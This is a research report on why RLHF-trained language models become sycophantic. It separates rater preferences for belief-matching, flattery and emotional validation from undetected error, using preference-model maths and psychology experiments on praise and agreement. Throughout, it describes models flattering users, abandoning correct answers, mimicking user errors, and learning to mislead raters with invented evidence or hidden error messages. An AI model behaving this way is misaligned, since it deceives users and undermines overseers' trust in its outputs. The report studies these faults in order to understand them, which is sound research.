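# Belief-matching, flattery and validation: separate rater preferences behind sycophancy in language models

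## How ratings train a model, and which behaviours are called sycophancy

A language model is a program that continues text. To turn one into an assistant, a company trains it further, and much of that training uses people's judgments of which answers are better. The resulting assistants tend to agree with users even when they are wrong, overpraise their work, and endorse feelings that a candid friend might question. Researchers call this well-known fault sycophancy.

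The usual explanation for sycophantic answers is that people rate them highly. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 88.7% agreed that training on preferences is the primary cause. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain what people like about these answers. A rater may prefer an answer that repeats what he already believes because he thinks it is true. Or he may enjoy being complimented, or being told he was right to lose his temper. Training on these different preferences may produce different faults.

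The worry goes back to 2021, when Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* described a possible "Sycophant" model that pursues only human approval. Cotra warned that fallible evaluators would sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good. Her examples, such as a financial adviser that steers customers into Ponzi schemes that appear to earn very high returns, depend on what evaluators fail to notice and very little on their vanity.

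### From a choice to a trained model

In this report, a *rater* is a person who compares or scores a model's responses and whose judgments are used to train it. A *user* is the person whose message the model answers. Sometimes one person is both.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version. Companies vary the details, but the main steps are these.

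Training a model on ratings starts with asking people to compare responses. Anthropic's raters chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Each pair gives a *preference label*, which records that a rater preferred one response to the other but not why. Anthropic's raters could also indicate how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

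The labels then train a *preference model*, also called a reward model. This is a language model altered so that, given a prompt and a response, it outputs a single number instead of more text. The gap between two responses' scores stands for the chance that a rater would choose one over the other:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being picked by the rater. A one-point lead raises A's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the preference model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

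This step doesn't define a good answer, so any feature of the text that helps predict raters' choices can raise the score, including features that raters would be embarrassed to admit they like. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. With this much disagreement, a preference that changes a few choices in a hundred would be hard to spot, but it could still have a consistent effect over tens of thousands of labels.

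In the last step the preference model takes the raters' place. The language model writes responses to a fresh stock of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the quantity to maximize became

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

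where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability before this step began, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from straying far from its starting point in pursuit of points.

Bai and colleagues split their labels in half, trained a preference model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of them while tracking its score on the other. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the score from the preference model used for training was higher. From then on, the language model was partly exploiting quirks of that preference model.

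Another way to optimize, *best-of-N sampling*, takes less computation and leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, and the preference model selects the one with the highest score. Developers can also replace some of the human raters with an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels or scores responses. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic trained the preference model for Claude 2 on human judgments of helpfulness and a language model's judgments of harmlessness.

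### Five behaviours under one name

In ordinary English, a sycophant praises powerful people insincerely and for gain. Research on language models has mostly dropped the motive, which nobody can observe directly, and the resulting definition is rather loose. Sharma and colleagues use two definitions. In their abstract, sycophancy means matching the user's beliefs at the expense of truth, but in the body of the paper it means any case in which a model "seeks human approval in unwanted ways". Praise and comfort fit the second definition but not obviously the first.

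*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) also found that none of the studies it reviewed measured how people perceive the responses called sycophantic. The term implies that these responses please people, but researchers had not checked whether they do. It is therefore safer to define each form of sycophancy by what the model does.

*Opinion conformity* is a shift in the model's stated view or answer toward one that the user has expressed. A user writes, "I've always thought homework does young children no good. Does it?" and the model replies that the case for homework is weak. Another user, who says that homework builds character, asks the same question and gets an encouraging summary of its benefits. Either reply might be acceptable on its own, but the fault is that the answer changed with the user's view. The question can also be a factual one.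 Sharma and colleagues took quiz questions, had the user suggest an answer while admitting to being unsure, and measured how much the model's accuracy changed.

In *capitulation*, a model abandons a correct answer when the user questions it. For example, a user asks how many moons Mars has, and the model correctly answers two. The user writes, "Hm, are you certain?", and the model apologizes and says there is only one. The user expressed doubt without offering another answer, which makes the behaviour easy to test but harder to interpret. Batzner and colleagues point out that such tests do not separate sycophancy from an ordinary lack of robustness. A model might change its answer under any sort of prodding.

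*Inflated feedback* means that the model rates the user's work more highly than it rates the same work when the prompt doesn't mention the user's stake in it. For example, a user pastes in a short story with the note "My first one, I worked on it all winter," and the model calls it vivid and assured. Without the note, the model's feedback is that the middle drags and the ending comes from nowhere. To test for this, Sharma and colleagues added either "I wrote" or "I really like" to a request for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution. They count both phrases as signs of the user's preference, but the difference matters for explaining the result, because someone who wrote a poem has something to lose from criticism beyond an opinion that the poem is good.

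*Mimicry* is a less obvious behaviour, in which the model repeats a user's mistake that it could have corrected. For example, a student asks, "Why did Dickens make Heathcliff so cruel?" and the model writes three paragraphs on Dickens and cruelty, even though it names Emily Brontë when asked directly who wrote *Wuthering Heights*. A test for mimicry therefore has to establish first that the model has the right information. Sharma and colleagues confirmed that each assistant could say who wrote 15 famous poems before testing it on 300 requests that credited those poems to the wrong poet.

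In *emotional validation*, the model affirms that the user's feelings or reactions are justified. For example, a user writes, "My flatmate ate my leftovers and I haven't spoken to her for two weeks. I'm still livid." The model replies that the anger makes complete sense and anyone would feel the same, without asking about the flatmate. Anger is sometimes justified, and this behaviour is hard to distinguish from ordinary kindness. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, try to distinguish them by contrasting emotional validation with empathy, which involves understanding another person's situation as well as responding to their mood.

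Ye and colleagues, who reviewed 70 papers, sort sycophantic behaviours by their target. Opinion conformity, capitulation and mimicry target the user's position. Inflated feedback and emotional validation target the user as a person, and researchers have studied them much less. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with open agreement with a checkable error, 12 with open praise and 11 with open validation of feelings. The experts in their survey also rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Capitulation scored highest, and unwarranted praise scored 1.74. But when a model deferred to the person only through its tone, or by leaving criticism out, the average was 0.14, close to neutral. Individual experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophantic.

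### What a rater might be rewarding

All five are model behaviours. Rater preferences are separate and need their own definitions, especially because some of the same words describe both.

*Belief-matching* is a rater's preference for a response because it agrees with what the rater already believes. The belief may be about anything, from tax policy to the quality of the rater's own prose. *Flattery* in a response is undeserved praise of the user or the user's work, and the rater preference of the same name is the enjoyment of such praise. Flattery need not involve a false statement. Du and colleagues note that flatterers often emphasise partial truths and leave out faults. *Emotional validation*, as a preference, is a rater's enjoyment of being told that their feelings are justified.

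A rater may also choose a bad response without having any of these preferences, only because they miss the fault. We call this explanation *undetected error*. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Broken links seem unlikely to confirm a rater's beliefs or flatter anyone.

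A single response can satisfy a rater's preferences for belief-matching, flattery and validation all at once. Suppose a user writes, "I wrote this essay and think it is ready," and has to choose between two replies. One points out that the conclusion contradicts the second paragraph. The other reads, "It's ready. You have a real gift for argument, and you're right to feel good about this." The user picks the second, which agrees with their belief about the essay, compliments them, and approves of how they feel. Any of these could explain the choice. The user could also have picked it because they looked for the contradiction and failed to find it.

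The preference label is the same whether a rater favoured a response for its agreement, praise or reassurance. If the three nearly always occur together in the training data, the preference model has little basis in the labels for scoring them separately, and the developer cannot tell from the labels which of them will carry over to a new situation.

### Raters who wrote the prompt, and raters who did not

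In the essay example, the rater was also the user. Suppose instead that a contractor later reads the same exchange and chooses between the same replies. She did not write the essay, so the compliment cannot flatter her and the reassurance is not for her. Belief-matching can still affect her choice, but the beliefs being matched are her own. The pleasing reply agrees with her if she has read the essay and thinks it is good, but if she thinks it is poor, the reply contradicts her and she has a reason to mark it down.

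She might still reward the praise because she thinks the user would like it. Instructions to raters can encourage this. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer what the writer of each prompt had intended, and warned that these inferences could be wrong because most of the prompts came from customers rather than the raters themselves. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) reports an experiment in which outside annotators assessed conversations as if they were the users. Such guesses are probably rough. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared outsiders' readings of emotion in written texts with the writers' own reports, and found that both human annotators and language models had significant trouble identifying what the writers felt. They did not study chatbot ratings, but a rater judging how much a compliment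 would please a stranger faces a similar problem.

It therefore matters who gave the ratings. Bai and colleagues' raters wrote their own messages and then chose between the replies, so a reply could flatter them. It is unclear how much the replies did, because the raters were paid to keep conversations going and may have cared little about an essay they brought along for the purpose. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT mostly judged replies to other people's prompts, although they wrote some prompts themselves to get the first models started. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues deliberately had raters compare replies to someone else, a user who held a misconception. Those raters might have preferred a misleading reply because they missed the error or shared the misconception, but not because they enjoyed being praised.

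Ordinary customers have more at stake because they bring their own essays and quarrels to ChatGPT. They can also rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added those ratings as a further reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, but soon withdrew the update because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (reposted by lennxa), lists validating doubts and fuelling anger alongside flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It is less clear how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI had altered several things at once. The company judged that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

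## Theory: what each rater preference predicts

A preference label hides the rater's reasons, but different reasons should produce different patterns of choices. To work out those patterns, it helps to split up the score in the formula for a rater's choice, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad s = q + m\,b + p\,f + v\,e$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $s$ is the value that one rater places on a response. The quality of the response contributes $q$ to $s$. If the response agrees with what the rater believes, $b$ is 1 and $s$ rises by $m$. If it flatters the rater, $f$ is 1 and $s$ rises by $p$. If it affirms the rater's feelings, $e$ is 1 and $s$ rises by $v$. Each of $b$, $f$ and $e$ is 0 when its condition is not met.

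The split is only a way to explain the theory. Raters don't calculate this sum, and real responses agree or praise by degrees. But Sharma and colleagues did fit a model of this kind, which predicted raters' choices from 23 features of the responses, including how truthful and empathetic they were.

The belief-matching term can reflect either bias or a sincere attempt to judge accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that egocentric bias may lead raters to endorse responses that fit their own beliefs and worldviews. But a rater who cared only about accuracy would do much the same, because she has to judge accuracy by what she believes. When she is mistaken, training can't distinguish her ratings from those of a vain rater.

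Emotional validation may also need its own term. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's score for a response depends on the rater's emotional state. Prolonged strain might change which responses raters reward, whether or not those responses endorse anybody's belief. If so, $v$ could rise during a stretch of distressing work and fall afterwards, while $m$ stayed the same. If many raters work under the same conditions, the shift won't average out. The paper offers a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements of raters.

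### Two reviews of one essay

Suppose a rater has written a middling essay and has to choose between two reviews. One overstates the essay's merits and the other overstates its faults to the same degree, so the reviews are equal in quality. Neither mentions her feelings. Let $m = 0.6$ and $p = 0.9$, which are illustrative weights, not estimates.

If she thinks her essay is good, the praising review agrees with her. Belief-matching alone gives it a lead of 0.6, flattery alone gives it 0.9, and the two together give it 1.5. If she thinks her essay is poor, the critical review is the one that agrees with her, so belief-matching now counts against praise. The chances that she picks the praising review are:

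| The rater's opinion of her essay | Belief-matching alone | Flattery alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Poor | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Every explanation predicts that a writer who is confident in her essay will prefer praise, so we can't use labels from confident writers to distinguish between the explanations, however many we collect. Labels from writers with a low opinion of their essays are much more informative, because belief-matching predicts that these writers will choose criticism and flattery predicts that they will choose praise.

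We can recover the weights $p$ and $m$ using data from both kinds of writer. The score difference $s_A - s_B$ is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of not choosing it. It equals $p + m$ for confident writers and $p - m$ for doubtful writers, so half the sum of these two values is $p$ and half their difference is $m$. If the praising review were also the better one, the extra quality would raise our estimate of $p$ without changing our estimate of $m$. Experimenters who want to measure the preference for flattery therefore have to control quality carefully.

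Ordinary preference data don't record what the writer thought of her essay. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for information like this, which affects the label but is never given to the preference model. Standard training averages over it. If half the writers are confident and half doubtful, and all of them have both preferences, they choose the praising review about 70% of the time. If they have only the preference for flattery, they choose it 71% of the time. Detecting this difference would take a great many labels, and a slightly smaller $p$ would explain it just as well.

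### When the rater cannot see the mistake

Undetected error changes a different part of the formula. The rater can judge quality only from what she can see, so her estimate of $q$ in effect replaces $q$. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by assuming that she forms a belief about what happened and scores the response by its expected value under that belief.

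Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software. A rater compares two attempts. The installation fails in both, but in one the assistant has hidden the error message. If the rater takes the absence of error messages as a good sign, she prefers that attempt, and training rewards the hiding. They prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is trained on such ratings and falls short of the best behaviour will appear to perform better than it does, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both.

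If a right answer and a wrong one look equally good, raters choose the wrong one half the time, so an unnoticed mistake does not by itself give an answer an advantage. Raters choose the wrong answer more than half the time only if something visible, such as a confident tone or a neat argument, makes it look better.

Training can find such features. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and paid them more when they judged correctly. RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy. But on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. In a similar experiment, raters had ten minutes to judge computer programs,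 and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The raters had given the model no work to praise and no opinion to echo, so neither flattery nor belief-matching is a natural explanation.

Undetected error can look like belief-matching because the rater misses the mistake in both cases. If a rater prefers a response that credits Dickens with *Wuthering Heights* because she already believes he wrote it, that is belief-matching, and she would have chosen the other response had she believed that Brontë wrote the book. It is undetected error if she has no view about the author and picks whichever response reads better. Experimenters can tell the two apart by asking raters what they believe before showing them the responses. Giving raters more time or a search engine is a weaker test, because it should reduce undetected error but may also change their beliefs, and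 belief-matching would then favour the truth too.

### How a small preference grows in training

In the essay example, a rater's preference changes only some of her choices. Optimization can turn this into a much stronger habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far training moves any behaviour $g$ that can be scored, such as whether a response agrees with the user. When the penalty $\beta$ for straying from the starting model is large, the result is approximately

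$$\text{change in the average of } g \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

where $r$ is the preference model's score. (Their paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of this penalty.) The covariance is over the responses that the model gives before this step. It is positive if responses that show more of the behaviour tend to score higher.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to agreement with a user's false belief. But covariances add, so we can also apply it to the separate terms. If the preference model has learned the raters' score exactly, the change in praise is about

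$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(f,q) + m\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,b) + p\,\mathrm{Var}(f) + v\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,e)\right]$$

The term $m\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,b)$ means that raters who don't care about praise can still produce a flattering model if responses that agree with them also tend to praise them.

For example, suppose that before training, 40% of a model's responses both agree with the rater and praise her, 40% do neither, 10% only agree and 10% only praise. The raters' only preference is for belief-matching, with $m = 0.6$. Training to the optimum with $\beta = 1$ raises agreement from 50% to 65% of responses, and praise from 50% to 59%. If the penalty is a quarter as large ($\beta = 0.25$), agreement reaches 92% and praise 75%. If praise and agreement had been unrelated before training, praise would have stayed at 50%. Flattery in a trained model is therefore not enough to show that its raters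 like being flattered.

The size of the change also depends on how much the model's behaviour varied to begin with. A model that almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, produces few agreeable wrong answers for training to favour.

Shapira and colleagues also show that agreement gains an advantage over correction only if the labels favour it in *mixed pairs*, where one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. In the simplest case, the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins determines the direction of the change under light training. In terms of the split score, this average is $m$ plus any difference in praise or reassurance between the responses, minus the quality lost by being wrong.

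The researchers then measured the combined effect of these preferences in publicly available preference models. For each quiz question on which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made the chosen responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. The test does not show which preference was responsible, since the responses that endorsed the user may also have been warmer.

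### What each preference predicts, form by form

For simplicity, we assume that raters judge responses to their own messages. We call a prediction *direct* if it follows from the definition of the preference alone. Other predictions also require an assumption about what raters believe or enjoy.

Belief-matching directly predicts opinion conformity. If a user says that homework doesn't help young children and prefers the reply that agrees, that preference trains the model to agree. A reply can agree without praising the user, so flattery predicts the same result only if people hear agreement as a compliment to their judgment, as some surely do.

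Capitulation is harder to derive. Sharma and colleagues challenged a model's answer with the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This states a belief that the answer is wrong, so belief-matching directly predicts that the user will prefer a reply that withdraws the answer. But it doesn't predict which answer the model will give instead, because the user hasn't named one. If the user asks only "Are you sure?", belief-matching predicts withdrawal only if we assume that the question expresses disbelief, and it may just express curiosity. Flattery predicts capitulation only if people enjoy deference much as they enjoy praise. Under undetected error, the user doesn't know the answer and may take an apology as a sign that the model has checked its work.

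Flattery applies most directly to inflated feedback. A user who enjoys undeserved praise of his story will prefer the review that supplies it, whether or not he has said what he thinks of the story. Belief-matching directly predicts the same preference if he has said the story is good. If he has said only that he wrote it, the prediction depends on the assumption that authors usually think well of their own work. The tests by Sharma and colleagues also included users who said they disliked a text. For these users, belief-matching predicts harsher feedback, while flattery makes no direct prediction because there is nothing of the user's to praise.

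In mimicry, the model goes along with the user's mistake, which belief-matching predicts directly. The response may contain no compliment, so flattery can explain it only if silence about an error also pleases people, by sparing them embarrassment. Du and colleagues offer some support for this idea. They use the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of *face*, the image of oneself that one presents to others, to argue that a sycophantic response can protect a user's face by withholding a correction as well as by praising. This extension is reasonable, but if we call every tactful silence flattery, it becomes hard to find a mistake that flattery wouldn't explain.

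A preference for emotional validation directly predicts validating replies. A preference for belief-matching can predict them too, because "I am right to be furious with my flatmate" expresses a belief as well as a feeling. The two preferences predict different replies when the user writes, "I'm still livid, and I know I'm overreacting." A user who prefers belief-matching wants the reply to agree that the reaction is excessive, while a user who prefers validation wants to hear that anyone would be livid.

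| Behaviour | Belief-matching | Flattery | Emotional validation | Undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion conformity | Direct | If agreement feels like a compliment | If the opinion carries strong feelings | If agreement makes a wrong answer look sounder |
| Capitulation | Direct for withdrawing an answer that the user calls wrong; otherwise, if a question implies disbelief | If users enjoy deference as they enjoy praise | If giving way seems to affirm the user's unease | If an apology looks like careful checking |
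| Inflated feedback | Direct if the user has called the work good; otherwise, if authors usually think so | Direct | If praise seems to affirm pride in the work | If the user cannot find the faults that praise leaves out |
| Mimicry | Direct | If silence about an error saves face | If a correction seems to dismiss the user's feelings | If the uncorrected response reads better |
| Emotional validation | If the user believes the reaction is justified | If the reassurance includes praise | Direct | If the user cannot see what the reply leaves out |

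Most of the conditions in the table are plausible, so observing one of these faults in a model is weak evidence about the preference behind it. We need cases where the explanations make conflicting predictions.

### Four cases that separate the explanations

The doubtful essay writer is one such case. If people who think their work is poor still prefer undeserved praise, belief-matching can't be the whole explanation. If they prefer criticism of equal quality, belief-matching outweighs flattery, though they may still like flattery. Psychologists have run similar experiments on people with low opinions of themselves. People who call their work terrible may only be hoping that someone will contradict them, so it is better to ask for their opinion privately and beforehand. The experimenter should also keep praise separate from emotional validation, such as "It makes sense that you feel discouraged,"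 which affirms the writer's feelings without praising the essay.

If an outside rater replaces the writer, the compliments are no longer directed at the rater, so only belief-matching remains, and it depends on the rater's own beliefs. Suppose that all outside raters have this preference, again with $m = 0.6$, and 70% of them share a user's opinion. A reply that agrees with the user wins 56% of comparisons. When another user expresses the opposite opinion, the agreeing reply wins only 44%. Training on these labels would teach the model the raters' majority opinion rather than to agree with whoever is asking.

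Shapira and colleagues conjecture on similar grounds that models will become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses. This would be worth testing, but a positive result wouldn't do much to distinguish belief-matching from flattery, because people who rate replies to their own messages receive the compliments as well as having their beliefs repeated back to them. It would be more informative to find that outside raters favour excessive praise of an essay even when they think it is poor. They would then be choosing on the writer's behalf, perhaps out of politeness. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that raters may prefer a supportive or face-saving reply even when they don't share the user's belief. The raters in real datasets aren't always clearly either users or outsiders. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, for example, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin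 and colleagues (2026) contrast crowdworkers playing the part of users with real users who vote. They found only a weak and localized preference for validating responses.

Comparing blunt agreement with warm disagreement also separates the preferences. A parent who thinks homework is useless for young children might choose between "Yes, it's useless" and "You've clearly thought hard about your children's education, but I think you're wrong about this." If the two replies are otherwise equally good and the compliment is undeserved, belief-matching alone gives the blunt agreement a 65% chance of being chosen, flattery alone gives it 29%, and both together give it 43%. Testing all four combinations of agreement and praise is best, since the blunt reply may lose just because it is rude. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines praise in a way that suits this design, as exaggerated praise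 of the user, whether or not the user's claim is correct. The four combinations would also test the assumption that the terms add up. People may discount a compliment from someone who is about to contradict them, which would make praise worth less in a disagreeing reply than in an agreeing one.

The last case is a message that states no belief. A user who pastes in a poem and asks for comments probably has an opinion of it, and if most people who submit poems think well of them, belief-matching will still favour praise. If 80% of writers think well of their poems and $m = 0.6$, the praising review wins 59% of comparisons. A plain request for information is a cleaner test. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol and both replies give the correct temperature, but one begins by calling the question brilliant. There is no opinion to confirm and no error to miss, so if he prefers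 the reply that praises his question, the most likely reason is that he enjoyed the compliment.

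## Psychology experiments on agreement and praise between people

Edward E. Jones's book *Ingratiation* (1964) supplied much of the vocabulary social psychologists use to compare agreement with praise. It deals with the ways people illicitly make themselves attractive to someone whose favour they want. An ingratiator can praise the other person, which Jones called other-enhancement, or adopt the other person's opinions, which he called opinion conformity. Jones sorted these tactics by what the ingratiator does, so his categories don't establish whether the target enjoys them for the same reason or for different ones.

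*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled the research that followed. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked him. The effects also varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the person judging was its target or a bystander. But we can't learn much about the underlying preferences by comparing the average effects of different tactics, because one experiment's compliment may be lavish and another's agreement lukewarm. It is better to vary praise and agreement within the same experiment.

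### Being agreed with and being liked

Donn Byrne, a psychologist who studied attraction, tested how agreement affects liking. A student filled in a questionnaire about his opinions and later read answers attributed to a stranger. The experimenter had made up these answers to match the student's on a chosen proportion of the questions. The student then rated how much he would like the stranger and enjoy working with him. *Predicting Interpersonal Attraction toward Strangers Presented in Three Different Stimulus Modes* (Byrne and Clore, 1966) compared strangers presented on film, on tape and on paper, and reported that liking rose linearly with the proportion of matching answers.

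In 1965 Byrne and Rhamey varied both how much a stranger agreed with a student and what the stranger supposedly thought of the student, which was favourable, unfavourable or not given. Both affected how much the student liked the stranger. According to *Implied Evaluation as a Mediator of the Attitude Similarity – Attraction Relationship* (Condon, 1977), the researchers gave personal evaluations three times the weight of agreement on impersonal topics.

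In a 1966 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Philip Worchel, participants met a stranger in person instead of reading about one on paper. The stranger, a confederate of the experimenters, agreed with the participant on either 71% or 29% of the topics and gave either a favourable or an unfavourable opinion of him. Only the opinion of him affected how much he liked the confederate. Aronson and Worchel suggested that agreement usually pleases us because we assume that people who share our attitudes will like us, an assumption we don't need once we know what they think of us.

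Byrne and Griffitt (1966), in *Similarity versus liking*, argued that an earlier experiment found no effect of agreement in person because agreement ranged only from 29% to 71%. If liking rises in a straight line with agreement, that range produces only 42% of the difference in liking between no agreement and complete agreement, so the effect is easier to miss. They repeated the experiment with a wider range and found that both agreement and evaluation affected liking, even face to face. This result doesn't explain why agreement pleases people.

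### Does agreement please because it implies approval?

Condon's master's thesis tested Aronson and Worchel's explanation on 226 psychology students. Condon and William Crano's 1988 article, which is usually cited for this work, has a sample of the same size. Each student read a stranger's answers to 12 questions, which matched all, two-thirds, one-third or none of the student's own. About half of the students had first read a very positive evaluation of them by the stranger, and the rest had received no evaluation. Unlike earlier experiments, Condon's also asked how much the students thought they and the stranger agreed, and how much they expected the stranger to like them.

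Students who had received no evaluation from the stranger still inferred how much the stranger liked them from how much they agreed. Across the whole sample, the liking students expected from the stranger rose from 8.07 with no agreement to 11.67 with complete agreement, on a scale from 2 to 14. Their own liking for the stranger rose by a similar amount, from 8.53 to 11.84.

Condon separated the explanations using partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related when a third is held constant. Among the 115 students without an evaluation, the partial correlation between expecting to be liked by the other person and liking that person was 0.654 with perceived agreement held constant. The partial correlation between perceived agreement and liking was only 0.185 with expected liking held constant. Expected liking therefore accounted for 43% of the remaining variation in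 liking, and perceived agreement for 3%. Condon concluded that agreement had a real but trivial direct effect, and that we like people who agree with us because we expect them to like us.

The method favoured that conclusion, however. The questions about expected liking (would the stranger like you?) mirrored those about actual liking (would you like the stranger?), and people tend to answer similar questions similarly. Condon also measured expected liking with two questions but perceived agreement with only one. A single question is generally less reliable, and less reliable measures usually show weaker correlations. Partial correlations also cannot show whether liking or expected liking came first. Moss, Byrne and colleagues (1975), in *Informational Versus Affective Determinants of Interpersonal Attraction*, told people how attractive a stranger was supposed to be and asked them to supply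 his attitudes. The more attractive he was said to be, the more similar to themselves people assumed he was. Some of Condon's students may likewise have liked the stranger first and then assumed that he liked them back.

Later experiments support a weaker version of Condon's claim. In *Multiple mediators of the attitude similarity-attraction relationship*, Singh, Yeo and colleagues measured several possible links between agreement and liking in an experiment with 96 people. Inferred liking, the belief that the other person likes us, was a stronger link than a favourable judgment of that person's qualities. *On the Importance of Trust in Interpersonal Attraction from Attitude Similarity* reports that trust had its own effect beyond those of inferred liking, respect and positive feeling. Trust fits belief-matching better than a wish for approval does, since we have reason to trust someone whose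 other opinions seem right to us.

Similarity doesn't always lead people to expect approval, either. Santee and Jackson, in *Similarity and Positivity of Self-Description as Determinants of Estimated Appraisal and Attraction*, found that people expected a stranger to think better of them if they fit his preferences, but not if he just described himself as they described themselves. Opinions may be an exception, because someone who holds an opinion presumably approves of holding it.

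In Condon's data, agreement raised liking by about as much among students who already had the stranger's approval in writing as among those who didn't. If agreement pleases only as a clue to approval, it should have mattered less to the first group. The likely reason it didn't is that the students didn't quite believe the compliments. They rated strangers who praised them as less sincere than those who gave no evaluation (5.23 against 5.62 on a seven-point scale), but rated strangers who agreed with them completely as more sincere than those who never did (5.78 against 4.88). Agreement may therefore convey approval more persuasively than praise does, because it doesn't look like an attempt to please.

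### What implied approval would do to the distinction

The theory gave agreement a weight $m$ and praise a weight $p$ in a rater's score. Suppose now that a rater also values any sign that the writer of a response approves of her. Let $\kappa$ be the value of one unit of approval, and let agreement convey $\lambda$ units and praise $\mu$ units. The two weights then become

$$m = m_0 + \kappa\lambda, \qquad p = p_0 + \kappa\mu$$

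where $m_0$ is the part of belief-matching that has nothing to do with approval, and $p_0$ is whatever else she enjoys about praise. An experiment that varies only agreement measures $m$ as a whole. It would find a preference for agreement even if $m_0$ were zero and the rater cared only about being liked.

Belief-matching would still predict opinion conformity, but the rater's choices should respond differently to other features. If $m$ is again 0.6 and 0.5 of it comes from implied approval, a reply that contradicts the rater but convinces her that its writer respects her could recover most of what it lost by disagreeing. An outside rater who shares the user's opinion but doesn't take a reply to someone else as a sign of approval for herself would choose the agreeing reply only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the user. If $m_0$ were the whole 0.6, warmth would not make up for disagreement,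 and the outside rater would choose the agreeing reply as often as the user does.

Approval in this sense is broader than emotional validation. "You're right about homework" may suggest that the writer respects the reader, but it doesn't address whether the reader's feelings are justified. Condon asked about being liked, so his results connect agreement with enjoying approval in general, but don't show that people interpret agreement as comfort.

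An experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) suggests that $m_0$ isn't zero. They had 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it, read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Both groups judged the study that supported their view to be more convincing and better conducted. The experimenters swapped the two studies' methods for half of the readers, so a sounder method can't explain the difference.

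The studies in this experiment didn't address the reader, and their supposed authors had never heard of her, so she had no reason to infer that anyone liked or approved of her. She may still have enjoyed being proved right. Some of the difference may even have been reasonable, since a result that contradicts everything else a person believes deserves a closer look.

### Judging praise accurate and enjoying it

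Psychologists have also studied people like the doubtful essay writer, who thinks her work is poor and receives praise for it. Self-consistency theory held that people want others to see them as they see themselves, and self-enhancement theory held that people want others to think well of them. The theories make opposite predictions about people with a low opinion of themselves, and by the 1970s experiments had supported both. Sidney Shrauger suggested in 1975 that the experiments had measured different things. People favoured feedback that fitted their view of themselves when asked whether it was accurate, but favoured praise when asked how it made them feel.

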